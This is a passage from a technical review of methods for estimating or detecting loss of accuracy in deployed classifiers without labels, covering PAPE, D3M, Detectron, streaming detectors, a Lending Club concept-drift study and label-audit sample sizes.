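which is the correct value for the new data. CBPE skips the weights and would keep 0.80.

PAPE uses the new scores only to estimate accuracy, so the monitored model and its predictions do not change. Białek and colleagues contrast this with multicalibration, which adjusts a model in advance so that its scores are calibrated within many groups at once. A multicalibrated model stays calibrated when the mix of those groups changes, but its developers have to cover every shift that might occur, and the adjustment can alter its predictions. PAPE recalibrates separately for each batch after it arrives.

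### What has to hold

PAPE's guarantee applies only to covariate shift, so P(Y|X) must be the same in the reference and new data. If a recession cost many people their jobs while their age, education and address stayed the same, PAPE would keep using pre-recession employment rates. Any method that estimates accuracy without labels needs some assumption of this kind, because none can work under every possible shift.

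The old and new inputs must also overlap. If the new batch includes people over 70 and the reference set does not, reweighting the younger people cannot show how well the model works for the older ones. Kivimäki and colleagues recommend monitoring the inputs alongside any confidence-based estimate to catch such cases.

PAPE's estimate is also less reliable when the reference data and the new batch overlap weakly. Suppose 60 of 6,000 reference people belong to a group that makes up a fifth of the new batch. Each of the 60 then gets a weight of about 20, and their outcomes largely determine the estimate for that fifth. With so few people, the observed accuracy for the group could easily be six points too high or too low. PAPE also needs more labelled cases to estimate the weights well as the number of inputs grows, so it works best on tables with few columns.

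### The rival methods

Białek and colleagues compared PAPE with CBPE and six other methods. The simplest uses the accuracy on the reference set as its estimate, on the assumption that nothing has changed.

Difference of confidences (DoC) assumes that accuracy changes in proportion to average confidence. Its basic form subtracts the drop in average confidence from the accuracy on the reference data. If that accuracy was 85% and average confidence has since fallen from 90% to 84%, the estimate is 79%. This corrects for a model that is always overconfident by the same amount. The census test used a fuller version, which learns the proportion from many artificial shifts created by resampling the reference data.

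Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a confidence cut-off so that the share of reference cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. The share of new cases above the same cut-off is the estimated accuracy on the new data. For example, if the model was right on 80% of the reference cases and 80% of them have confidence above 0.7, the cut-off is 0.7. If only 72% of the new cases exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 72%.

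Importance weighting uses the same weights as PAPE but applies them directly to the reference results. Its estimate is the weighted share of reference predictions that were right. Because each prediction counts as either right or wrong, this estimate is noisier than an average of probabilities when the shift is small.

Confidence optimal transport compares the new scores with the old labels and treats the distance between them as the error rate. Reverse testing trains a new model on the monitored model's predictions for the new batch, then tests the new model on the labelled reference cases.

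### The census test

Białek and colleagues used five prediction tasks from Folktables, a public collection based on US census surveys. The tasks concerned income, employment, public health insurance, moving house and travel time to work. They made a separate dataset for each task in each of the 50 states, 250 in all. For each dataset, they trained five common types of model on data from 2015, used 2016 as the labelled reference set, and split 2017 and 2018 into batches of 2,000 people. After they dropped models that did worse than chance and datasets with too few reference cases, 959 pairs of dataset and model remained, with 36,557 batches.

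For each batch, they compared the estimate with the accuracy calculated from the true answers. They divided the error by the standard error, which is how much accuracy typically varies between random samples of 2,000 people from the reference data. For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. The table gives the average error in these units. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one.

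| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Reverse testing | 2.31 | 1.85 | 2.06 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 2.10 | – | – |
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

PAPE had the lowest error on all three measures. Its lead over CBPE and importance weighting looks small, but random variation limits how low the error can go. If accuracy varied only by chance from batch to batch, an estimate equal to the model's underlying accuracy would still have an average error of about 0.8. PAPE's error is fairly close to that, and amounts to less than one percentage point for a model with 80% accuracy.

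PAPE's main advantage is making fewer large mistakes. Białek and colleagues found that its average error in estimating accuracy was 10% lower than CBPE's, and 27% lower when they squared the errors before averaging, which gives large ones more influence. Its lead over the other methods was also larger in batches where accuracy had changed a lot. When accuracy had changed by less than two standard errors, assuming no change was accurate enough.

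Reverse testing and confidence optimal transport estimated accuracy less well than assuming no change in accuracy, and average thresholded confidence was barely better than that assumption, so none of the three justified its complexity. The methods designed only to estimate accuracy also did badly on F1, and difference of confidences estimated F1 no better than assuming it had not changed.

An owner who can get labels on request could instead check a random sample from each batch. To match PAPE's squared error on accuracy, the sample would have to include about 760 of the 2,000 people. This comparison favours PAPE because census answers change slowly from year to year, which suits its central assumption. A random sample would still estimate accuracy correctly if a recession broke that assumption.

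Białek and colleagues ran a second test on eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark with stronger shifts. PAPE again did best, with an average error of 1.52 on accuracy, compared with 1.59 for importance weighting, 1.79 for CBPE and 2.11 for assuming no change. Kivimäki and colleagues had earlier rejected TableShift for their tests because the relation between inputs and outcomes also differs in its datasets, so PAPE seems to tolerate some violation of its assumption that this relation stays the same. But the methods had labelled examples from both the original and the shifted data, and a model in service whose data had just shifted would not have labels for the new data.

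### When plain average confidence is enough

Kivimäki and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the PAPE study, compared average confidence with the basic form of DoC and with ATC. They used artificial data with two inputs to control the shift exactly. In one dataset a straight line separated the two classes, and in the other the boundaries followed a circle. They trained seven types of model on data in which 20% of the cases were hard to predict, then raised that share in stages to 60%. Each estimate used 500 cases. The table shows the average error in percentage points over all models and stages, with and without first calibrating the model on unshifted data.

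| Method | Straight line, uncalibrated | Straight line, calibrated | Circle, uncalibrated | Circle, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 2.4 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Difference of confidences | 3.2 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.6 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 12.6 |

Calibrated average confidence had the lowest average error on both datasets, but it wasn't the best method for every model. With a random forest on the straight-line data at the largest shift, ATC was off by 1.6 points and calibrated average confidence by 2.9. With a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a case by the most similar training cases, ATC was off by 28 points in the same conditions, and uncalibrated DoC did best. In the 2025 journal version, Kivimäki and colleagues conclude that average confidence often beats more complex methods, but that the ranking depends heavily on the situation.

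The census results fit this conclusion fairly well, even though PAPE came first. CBPE estimates accuracy as average confidence after calibration, and it again beat both DoC and ATC. Only the two methods that reweight the reference data did better.

Average confidence can also fail badly, as it did on the circle data. A logistic regression can only draw a straight boundary, so it gave similar scores to easy and hard cases. After calibration, its calibration error was 0.1% on familiar data. As hard cases became more common, its accuracy fell from 80% to 52%, but the accuracy estimate from average confidence barely fell and ended about 27 points too high. Across all models and stages, the error of calibrated average confidence had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the calibration error on the shifted data. PAPE's weights are meant to correct this kind of fault, but Kivimäki and colleagues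 did not include PAPE in the comparison.

Estimation errors can be much larger on images than on census data. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) estimated sensitivity (the share of each class that a model finds) and precision (the share of its predictions for a class that are right) on artificially shifted CIFAR-10 images. Estimates from raw confidence were off by about 40 points on average. Temperature scaling reduced this error to 22 points, and DoC reduced it to 26. ATC, which came close to last on census data, had the smallest error here at 17 points, and fitting it separately for each class halved that to 8.5.

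Researchers are still looking for a method that works in more settings. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) found that several competing methods struggled to estimate large changes in performance when only a few inputs shifted, and reported much smaller errors for its own method. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that data shift amplifies a model's biases, which distorts any estimate based only on that model's outputs. Its method therefore also uses a separate, large general-purpose model.

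### Gradual change and requests for labels

All these estimates compare the new data directly with the reference set, which may be years old. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) instead compares each batch with the one before it. The method also measures the uncertainty of its own estimate and triggers labeling when that uncertainty becomes too high.

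The program starts with one labelled batch. When a new batch arrives, the program matches its cases with those in the previous batch so that the total distance between matched cases is as small as possible. A case can be matched with several others, each with a share of the match. The program follows these matches back through all the batches to link every new case to labelled cases in the first batch, and uses their labels to estimate the new case's label. It then compares the estimated labels with the model's predictions.

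Suppose a network predicts that a portrait shows a woman, and the portrait's links to women have a total share of 0.7 and its links to men 0.3. The prediction has an estimated 70% chance of being right, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.46. If all the links led to women, the standard deviation would be zero. The method averages the standard deviations over the batch. If the average exceeds 0.1, it requests labels for the half of the batch with the highest uncertainty and keeps those labels for later batches. The average would exceed 0.1 if a quarter of the predictions were as uncertain as this one and the rest were certain, but not if only a fifth were.

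Koebler and colleagues first tried this on two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class, which they rotated 2 degrees at a time. After a large rotation, a point from one crescent lies where the other used to be, so matching it directly with the original data gives the wrong label. Matching in small steps can track the crescents as they turn. For a small neural network, the average error in estimated accuracy was 35 points for average confidence, 38 for importance weighting and 23 for direct matching. It was 10 for step-by-step matching and 2 with requests for labels. Requesting labels for the most uncertain cases made the estimate no more accurate than requesting them for random cases, but it took 10 requests over the 100 steps instead of 23.

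Small mismatches can accumulate over many steps, and the method's guarantee weakens with each step. On a dataset of rotating clusters, step-by-step matching alone was off by about 30 points, and requesting labels reduced this to 3.

The most realistic test used portraits from American high-school yearbooks. Koebler and colleagues trained a network on pictures from 1930 to 1934 to classify students as male or female. They started monitoring it with labelled portraits from 1935 and followed it from 1936 to 2013. Its accuracy hardly changed until 1966, then fell sharply, and had partly recovered by 1996. They suggest hairstyles were one reason, since many young men around 1980 wore their hair much as women had in the 1930s.

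Only step-by-step matching detected the fall in accuracy. Average confidence, DoC, ATC, importance weighting and direct matching with the 1935 portraits all missed it. A network that has learned to associate long hair with women can be confident that a long-haired man is a woman, so its confidence may not fall when its accuracy does. When step-by-step matching could request labels, it also tracked the later recovery, and it requested more labels in the decades when the pictures were changing most.

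The method assumes that cases which look alike in consecutive batches have similar labels. If outcomes change while the inputs stay the same, each new case will match an earlier case that looks just like it and receive an outdated label. The links may then agree almost perfectly, leaving too little uncertainty to trigger a request.

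## Hospital patients: telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

A hospital may only need a warning when its model gets worse, not an estimate of the model's accuracy. Its patients change with the season, a new ward or an epidemic, but the predictions may remain as good as before. A shift is harmful if the deployed model makes more errors on the new data than on the old, and harmless otherwise. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) present Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), a method meant to react only to harmful shifts. They tested it on a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days.

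### Rival models that fit the same data

Different models can fit the same training data equally well. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients under 52, and it learns to predict death when blood pressure is low. Another model might predict death when blood pressure is low or the kidneys are failing. If failing kidneys nearly always come with low blood pressure in these patients, the two models make almost the same predictions, so they are about equally accurate.

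Many patients over 85 may have failing kidneys and normal blood pressure. The two models disagree about these patients, so one must be wrong, but the training data can't show which. If the hospital gets more young patients with low blood pressure, the mix of patients changes but the models still agree. A harmful shift should therefore make it easier to find a rival model that fits the old data but disagrees with the deployed model on the new data. The brain-scan monitor counted agreement among five fixed networks on each scan, whereas this approach searches for the greatest disagreement over a whole batch.

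### Detectron, the predecessor

D3M grew out of Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) introduced in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. Detectron trains the rivals directly, and it works as follows for a batch of N new, unlabelled cases.

1. Copy the deployed model and train the copy further, rewarding it for correct answers on the original training data and for contradicting the deployed model on the new cases.
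2. Give each new case a weight of 1/(N + 1), so that contradicting the model on all N cases is worth less than one correct answer on the original data. Stop if accuracy on held-out familiar data falls by more than 5%.
3. Set aside the new cases on which the copy disagrees with the deployed model, and train another copy on the rest. Continue for up to five copies. The disagreement rate is the share of new cases that at least one copy contradicts.
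4. Do the same with 100 batches of familiar cases. Warn if the new batch has a higher disagreement rate than 95% of them.

The comparison with familiar batches is essential because a large network trained for long enough learns to disagree with the deployed model on every case, including familiar ones. A second version of Detectron compares the entropy of the averaged predictions instead of the disagreement rate.

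An experiment on photographs supports the basic idea. As Ginsberg and colleagues added copies, the deployed model's accuracy rose on the cases where all the copies still agreed with it, so the copies tended to disagree with it first on cases it had gotten wrong.

Detectron's main drawback is that it needs the original training data and a new round of training for every batch. Privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping old patient records for this purpose.

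### The three stages of D3M

D3M replaces the training of rivals with random draws from the deployed model.

1. **Train.** Build a neural network whose last layer gives a bell curve for each class's raw score instead of a single number. The deployed model's prediction is the class with the highest average probability.
2. **Calibrate.** Take a random sample of m familiar cases that the network did not train on. For each case, draw a set of scores from the bell curves, convert them into probabilities, and pick a class at random according to those probabilities. Repeat this 5,000 times and record the largest disagreement with the deployed model. Do all this for 1,000 such samples.
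3. **Deploy.** Find the largest disagreement in the same way for m new cases. Warn if it reaches a high quantile of the 1,000 recorded values, such as the 90th percentile.

If ȳᵢ is the deployed model's prediction for case i and ŷᵢ,ₖ is the class picked in draw k, the disagreement rate of that draw is

dₖ = (1/m) · (number of cases with ŷᵢ,ₖ ≠ ȳᵢ),

and the recorded value is the maximum, φ = max(d₁, …, d_K), where K is the number of draws.

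For example, take ten patients and three draws. The first draw differs from the deployed model on two patients, the second on four and the third on one. The rates are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, so φ is 0.4. If the 90th percentile for familiar samples is 0.3, D3M raises an alarm.

The special last layer lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points on three benchmarks. After calibration, D3M no longer needs the training data, and it never retrains the network. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that calibration on tissue slides took less than a tenth of the computation that Detectron needed. But the hospital must be able to train the model's last layer, so it could not add D3M to a closed commercial product.

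### How close this is to average confidence

Because D3M chooses a class at random, it is more like an ordinary uncertainty alarm than its description suggests. If the model gives its prediction for a patient a probability of 80%, a random draw from the same probabilities will differ from that prediction 20% of the time. The expected disagreement rate of a draw is therefore one minus the model's average confidence. This is exact for the hospital data, where D3M used the probabilities unchanged, but not for the tissue slides, where it first made them more even.

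Taking the maximum raises the disagreement rate, but the rate still depends on the model's confidence. If the model has 80% confidence in each of 200 predictions, the largest of 5,000 disagreement rates will be around 0.30, and if confidence falls to 70%, it will be around 0.42. The method also draws each patient's scores separately, so a single draw does not correspond to one consistent rival model.

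Nguyen and colleagues found that D3M depends on picking a class at random. When they always took the most probable class instead, the largest disagreement was around 5% on both familiar and harmful data, so the two were nearly indistinguishable. With random picks, it was 30% to 50% on familiar data and often five to ten percentage points higher on harmful data. D3M is therefore much like the detectors that track a model's average uncertainty in a data stream.

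### The hospital test

The patient data came from GEMINI, a Canadian research programme that collects records from general internal medicine wards. The study used records from more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. Each record had about 900 inputs, including age, diagnoses, and the laboratory results and vital signs from the first 48 hours after admission. D3M examined batches of 200 patients.

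In the first test, Nguyen and colleagues trained the model on data up to mid-2017, calibrated it on the second half of that year, and applied it to each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The patients changed over this period, which included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, but the model's ability to rank patients by risk hardly declined. With the false-alarm setting at 5%, D3M raised few alarms, and fewer than the rival methods.

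In the second test, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to groups that mixed patients in that age range with patients over 85. The model's ranking of patients by risk became clearly worse as the share of older patients grew. D3M flagged the decline, but so did every other method.

The first test is the better evidence that D3M is selective, since D3M raised no alarm and the other methods did react to the harmless changes. However, the death rates made both tests easier. About 4% of the patients in the early training data died within 14 days, and the figure stayed between 2.95% and 4.5% in later half-years, so there was little reason for the model's average confidence to change. In the age test, the death rate was 0.82% in the youngest group and 7.82% in the oldest. Even a model that estimated every patient's risk correctly would probably be less confident about the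 older group, so D3M might have raised an alarm even if the model's predictions had not become less accurate. A harder test would use patients who are much sicker but whose deaths the model predicts equally well.

The practical benefit also depends on how soon outcomes arrive. The seven hospitals had about 18,200 patients in the first half of 2018, or about 200 every two days. The outcome is death within 14 days, so D3M could give a warning about two weeks before the outcomes for a group of 200 were complete. Those outcomes would include only about eight deaths, too few to judge the model well. But if the hospitals tested every 200 patients at the 5% setting, they should expect about nine false alarms a year even if nothing changed.

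### Detection in small batches

Three public benchmarks show how often the methods detect a shift known to be harmful. In the first, a model trained on heart patients from Cleveland and Hungary is tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, California. In the second, a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs is tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set collected to resemble the original. In the third, a model trained to detect cancer in tissue slides is tested on slides from another hospital, which differ in staining and image capture.

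The table gives the share of batches in which each method detected the shift. The plain ensemble's alarm compares the entropy of its predictions on old and new data. The old-or-new classifier learns to tell the two datasets apart and raises an alarm if it does better than guessing on cases it has not seen.

| Data | Batch size | D3M | Detectron (disagreement) | Detectron (entropy) | Plain ensemble | Old-or-new classifier |
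|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 0.38 ± 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Heart disease | 20 | 0.25 ± 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Heart disease | 50 | 0.69 ± 0.33 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Photographs | 10 | 0.40 ± 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Photographs | 20 | 0.45 ± 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Photographs | 50 | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
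| Tissue slides | 10 | 0.89 ± 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Tissue slides | 20 | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

D3M was excellent on tissue slides but weak on heart disease, where its detection rate was 0.69 ± 0.33. Its ± figures are standard deviations over ten training runs, so one trained model may detect the heart-disease shift nearly every time while another misses it more than half the time. With 200 patients, the rate rose to 0.99 ± 0.01. D3M's own comparison left out the entropy version of Detectron, so the best rival at 50 patients was the old-or-new classifier, at 0.98.

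Searching for disagreement helped most with very small batches. With ten tissue slides, Detectron detected the shift 97% of the time and the plain ensemble 14%. The members of a plain ensemble aren't trained to disagree on the new slides. On heart disease data, the plain ensemble matched Detectron at 100 patients, so a hospital with larger batches may gain little from the search.

The comparison favours D3M in two ways. The other methods' figures match those Ginsberg and colleagues published for a false-alarm rate of 5%, while D3M used 10%. Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly for how well they detected these same shifts, which a hospital can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. They then counted only the runs with less than 10% false alarms on familiar data, which a hospital could check before deployment.

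Detection rates also don't track how much accuracy the model loses. The shift in tissue slides lowered the deployed model's accuracy by five percentage points, compared with 11 for heart disease and 13 for photographs, yet it was by far the easiest to detect. An alarm from D3M therefore gives little idea of how much worse the model has become. Because all three shifts are harmful, a detector that reacts to any change would score as well on these benchmarks as one that reacts only to harmful changes.

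### What the guarantees assume

Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealized D3M that can search every model in a chosen family whose error on the old data is below a set limit. The proofs cover two-class problems and rest on three main assumptions:

- There is no concept drift.
- Each input has exactly one correct label, and some model in the family gives it every time. Hospital deaths break this assumption, since one of two patients with identical records may die and the other survive.
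- The cases are independent draws from the old or the new population.

Under these assumptions, the false-alarm rate exceeds the chosen level by at most a small amount, which shrinks exponentially as the training data grow. But this guarantee covers only shifts in which no well-fitting rival disagrees with the deployed model more often than before, so it excludes some shifts that leave accuracy intact. For example, if the blood-pressure model is right about patients over 85 and its rivals are wrong, the ideal D3M could raise an alarm even though the model still works.

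In an earlier version of the paper, Nguyen and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a condition under which greater disagreement would prove lower accuracy. The disagreement rate has to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the limit on the rival's error and κ is the limit on how much the share of any group of inputs can change. But the inputs on which two models disagree are such a group, so their share cannot rise by more than κ, and no real shift meets the condition. It is therefore plausible but unproven that a rise in disagreement means a shift is harmful.

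Detection can also fail when the deployed model makes many errors, so a more accurate model is easier to monitor. The heart-disease model was wrong on 24% of familiar cases. If a rival had the same error rate but never erred on the same cases, the two would disagree on 48% of familiar cases, and disagreement on new patients would have to exceed that level to stand out. For the tissue model, with an error rate of 6%, the level is only 12%. When rivals can disagree with the deployed model as much on familiar data as on new data, the theory predicts a detection rate not much better than the false-alarm rate, however large the batch.

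The working version of D3M doesn't meet the conditions of the proofs, because the draws with the greatest disagreement fit the old data too poorly to count as rivals. Nguyen and colleagues found that these draws were right on only 65% of the heart-disease training data, while the deployed model was right on 76% of held-out cases. For photographs the figures were 55% and 70%. The researchers compare D3M to a miscalibrated balance, which can still give a fair comparison because it distorts both sides equally. They accept that the distortion may cause D3M to miss some harmful shifts.

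In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues train a second model to estimate the deployed model's errors, and they track those estimates over time instead of disagreement. This measures harm more directly, but it depends on the second model remaining reliable after the shift.

### Disagreement among streaming trees

Models that learn continuously from a data stream pose a further problem, because the rival models must learn quickly from small windows of data. In *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*, Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the idea on ensembles of 100 incremental decision trees, a leading method for streams of tabular data.

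Their detector splits each batch into an earlier and a later window and copies the ensemble for each. It trains each copy on the cases in its window, using the ensemble's own predictions, flipped, as labels. It then measures how often each pair of members in a copy disagrees, and signals drift if a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds that these rates differ between the two copies.

The researchers tested it on 12 artificial streams of 90,000 cases, each with five changes, and repeated the test with ensembles of small neural networks. The table shows the average delay for sudden changes on six of the streams, with the number of false alarms in brackets. The last column gives the results of applying ADWIN to the true errors.

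| Stream | Disagreement, trees | Disagreement, neural networks | ADWIN on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF2 | 2,840 (12) | 910 (4) | 1,533 (5) |
| SEA0 | 2,025 (0) | 365 (1) | 320 (2) |
| SEA1 | 1,775 (6) | 980 (0) | 1,680 (0) |
| SEA2 | 2,275 (5) | 1,620 (1) | 1,750 (2) |
| Hyperplane 0 | 1,400 (17) | 685 (1) | 190 (6) |
| Hyperplane 1 | 2,000 (18) | 490 (0) | 360 (3) |

The trees were the slowest to raise an alarm on all of these streams, and they usually raised the most false alarms. They did better when the changes were gradual, beating ADWIN on five of the six streams. But on four of those five they also raised more false alarms, and frequent alarms will sometimes come soon after a change by chance.

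Sá Neves and colleagues attribute the result to the rigidity of the trees. An incremental tree learns mainly by adding branches, only when enough cases support them, and its earlier branches mostly stay the same. A short window of flipped labels therefore changes the tree very little, and the amount of disagreement reveals little about the new data. A neural network, by contrast, can adjust all its parameters at once. The study did not test this explanation directly, but Detectron's results are consistent with it. Detectron also used decision trees on the heart-disease data and detected the shift well, but it could train its rivals on the full stored dataset.

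The neural networks' success is also weaker evidence for monitoring without labels than it looks. The ensembles trained on each case with an intensity that depended on their current error rate, which can't be calculated without labels. As they learned the new relation between inputs and outcomes, their predictions changed, and the detector could pick up that change. A hospital model that stays fixed after deployment wouldn't provide this signal.

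## Loan defaults: drift that uncertainty cannot show

A loan model can get worse even when the applications it receives do not change, if the relation between those applications and loan outcomes changes. This is called pure concept drift. Solozobov simulated it in real lending records to see how four label-free measures would respond.

### The credit study

The data cover 1,370,742 loans that the online lender Lending Club made from 2008 to 2018. A logistic regression learned to predict default from the 2008 loans and then stayed fixed for ten years. For each later year, Solozobov calculated four measures:

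- **Score shift:** the population stability index between the model's predicted probabilities that year and in 2008.
- **Input shift:** the same index for inputs such as income, interest rate and credit score.
- **Entropy:** the average entropy of the model's predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Confidence shift:** the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap between the model's confidence that year and in 2008.

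The study compared the original records with three altered versions. In the first, Solozobov added random noise to income, debt-to-income ratio and use of available credit, increasing it each year until 2013. The second had the same noise, and the recorded outcomes were also reversed for 2% of loans in 2009, rising to 20% from 2013 on. The third kept the original inputs, but outcomes were reversed for 3% of loans, rising to 25%. The table shows the results for 2013.

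| Version of the records | Score shift | Input shift | Entropy | Confidence shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| Noisy inputs | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Noisy inputs and reversed outcomes | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Reversed outcomes only | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |

Reversing only the outcomes changed every measure by 0.000 in all ten years. If the reversals were random, they would have raised the 2013 default rate from 16% to about 33%.

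This result follows from the design, because the last version differs from the original only in the outcomes, which none of the measures uses. Any other result would have meant a mistake in the program. Solozobov therefore calls it a "structural verification". It demonstrates the limit clearly but is not a new finding about credit.

In a companion study of online payment fraud, Solozobov relabelled a growing share of fraudulent transactions as legitimate without changing the inputs. In the last month, the model's F1 score was 0.142 on the original records and 0.008 on the relabelled ones, but the label-free measures were again identical on both.

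The entropy column shows that entropy fell when noise disturbed the inputs. The study's software calculates entropy from the model's predicted probabilities alone, according to its PyPI page, *Governance Drift Toolkit*. The measure therefore reflects how far the predictions are from 50%, and has no separate term for unfamiliar inputs. Noise probably lowered entropy by spreading the predictions out. For example, if two applicants both have a 22% predicted chance of default, their average entropy is 0.76. If noise moves one to 12% and the other to 32%, the average falls to 0.72, although the inputs for both are now less reliable. An alarm set to trigger when entropy rises would have missed the noise.

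The study's alarm instead went off whenever entropy exceeded 0.5, which happened every year, even in the original records. That threshold is too low for this kind of loan. A perfectly calibrated model that gave every applicant a 13% chance of default, the actual rate in 2009, would have an entropy of 0.56 even without drift.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

The limit applies to every label-free monitor of a fixed model. Suppose two worlds have the same applicants, but 10% of them default in the first and 20% in the second. The model receives the same inputs in both, so its predictions and uncertainties are the same, as is any statistic calculated from them. An alarm with a 5% chance of sounding in the first world therefore has a 5% chance in the second, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

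This argument also applies to more elaborate measures of uncertainty, because ensemble members, dropout passes and rival models all use the same inputs and old labels. Random draws don't help either, because they are unrelated to the new outcomes. The argument no longer applies if the model keeps learning from new labels, or if the monitor has other information, such as the unemployment rate. To use the unemployment rate, though, someone still has to assume how it affects defaults.

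Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that the old labelled data and the new inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if they also determine the new P(Y|X), the chance of each outcome for a given input. If two versions of P(Y|X) both fit this evidence, some classifier has a different accuracy under each. The proof also applies to average thresholded confidence, the method introduced in the same paper.

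Even a visible change in the inputs can be ambiguous. Suppose a bank sorts applications into weak and strong, and a model predicts default for all the weak ones. The share of weak applications then rises from 26% to 38%. The table shows two possible explanations, with counts per 1,000 applications.

| Data | Weak applications | Defaults among them | Strong applications | Defaults among them | Model's error rate |
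|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 260 | 80 | 740 | 20 | 20% |
| New, if covariate shift | 380 | 117 | 620 | 17 | 28% |
| New, if label shift | 380 | 240 | 620 | 60 | 20% |

Under covariate shift, there are more weak applicants, but each is as risky as before. Under label shift, the default rate has tripled, but defaulters and payers each look the same as before. The model's error rate rises in the first case and stays the same in the second, and we cannot tell from the inputs which has happened. PAPE, which assumes covariate shift, would estimate an error rate of 28% in both cases. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with overlapping bell curves and conclude that no method can work for every kind of shift.

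### Whether real changes leave a trace

Defenders of label-free monitoring reply that inputs and outcomes usually change together in practice. Baier and colleagues, for instance, assumed that outcomes rarely change alone. A recession that makes borrowers default more often will probably also lower the incomes on their applications.

The original Lending Club records give this reply some support. The input shift was above 0.5 in every year from 2009, and the default rate rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017. But between 2013 and 2015, the default rate rose from 16% to 20% while all four label-free measures fell. A bank relying on them would have thought conditions were returning to normal.

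*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives a sharper example from US census data. A model that predicts income in California had an error rate of 17.1% there. The inputs in Washington, D.C., and South Dakota differed from California's by comparable amounts, but the error rate fell to 14.9% in D.C. and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. The size of the input shift therefore gave little indication of the harm to the model's accuracy.

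None of these studies measures how often real changes leave the inputs unchanged, so the claim that this is rare is an assumption. The assumption is least safe in fraud detection, because criminals make their transactions look legitimate. When inputs and outcomes change together, an alarm responds only to the inputs. In the credit study, reversing a fifth of the outcomes did not strengthen the signal produced by the input noise.

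### How many labels an audit needs

A small random sample of labels removes the need for these assumptions. If an auditor checks n predictions drawn at random and finds an error rate R̂, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far R̂ is likely to be from the true rate R:

P(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

For a margin ε of 5 percentage points and a confidence of 95%, the right side must be at most 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), or 738 labels. The same number is enough for ten thousand loans or ten million, whatever caused the errors. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many labels, about 2,950.

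Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, an error rate near 50%. For an error rate near 10%, the normal approximation gives the same margin with about 140 labels.

Sampling reduces the cost of labelling, but it can't make outcomes arrive sooner. While a bank waits for final outcomes, it can compare loans at the same age. For example, it can compare the share of this March's loans that are 90 days overdue by this September with the share of last March's loans that were 90 days overdue by last September. Solozobov describes such methods and warns that they fail if the timing of outcomes changes. The bank also never gets labels for rejected applicants.

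### Why uncertain cases make a biased sample

Labeling mainly the most uncertain predictions, as in active learning, may help find errors, but it distorts the estimated error rate. Suppose a bank's model makes 10,000 predictions. It is uncertain about 1,000 of them and wrong on 40% of these, and it is confident about the other 9,000 and wrong on 5%. The true error rate is (400 + 450) / 10,000, or 8.5%. An auditor who labels 500 uncertain and 300 confident cases should expect 200 + 15 errors, an apparent error rate of about 27%.

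The remedy is to divide each observed error by the probability that the auditor would select that case. The uncertain cases had a 1-in-2 chance and the confident cases a 1-in-30 chance, so each error counts as 2 in the first group and 30 in the second. The total is 200 × 2 + 15 × 30 = 850 errors, which gives the correct rate of 8.5%.

Reweighting removes the bias but does not guarantee a precise estimate. In this example the standard error is about 1.12 percentage points, compared with 0.95 for 800 cases drawn at random. The auditor chose too few confident cases, so a few more or fewer errors among them change the estimate a lot. A sample of 160 uncertain and 640 confident cases would reduce the standard error to 0.83.

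Every case must also have some chance of being selected for labeling. If the auditor never labels confident predictions, weighting the labeled cases cannot reveal errors among the confident ones, and concept drift can cause such errors.

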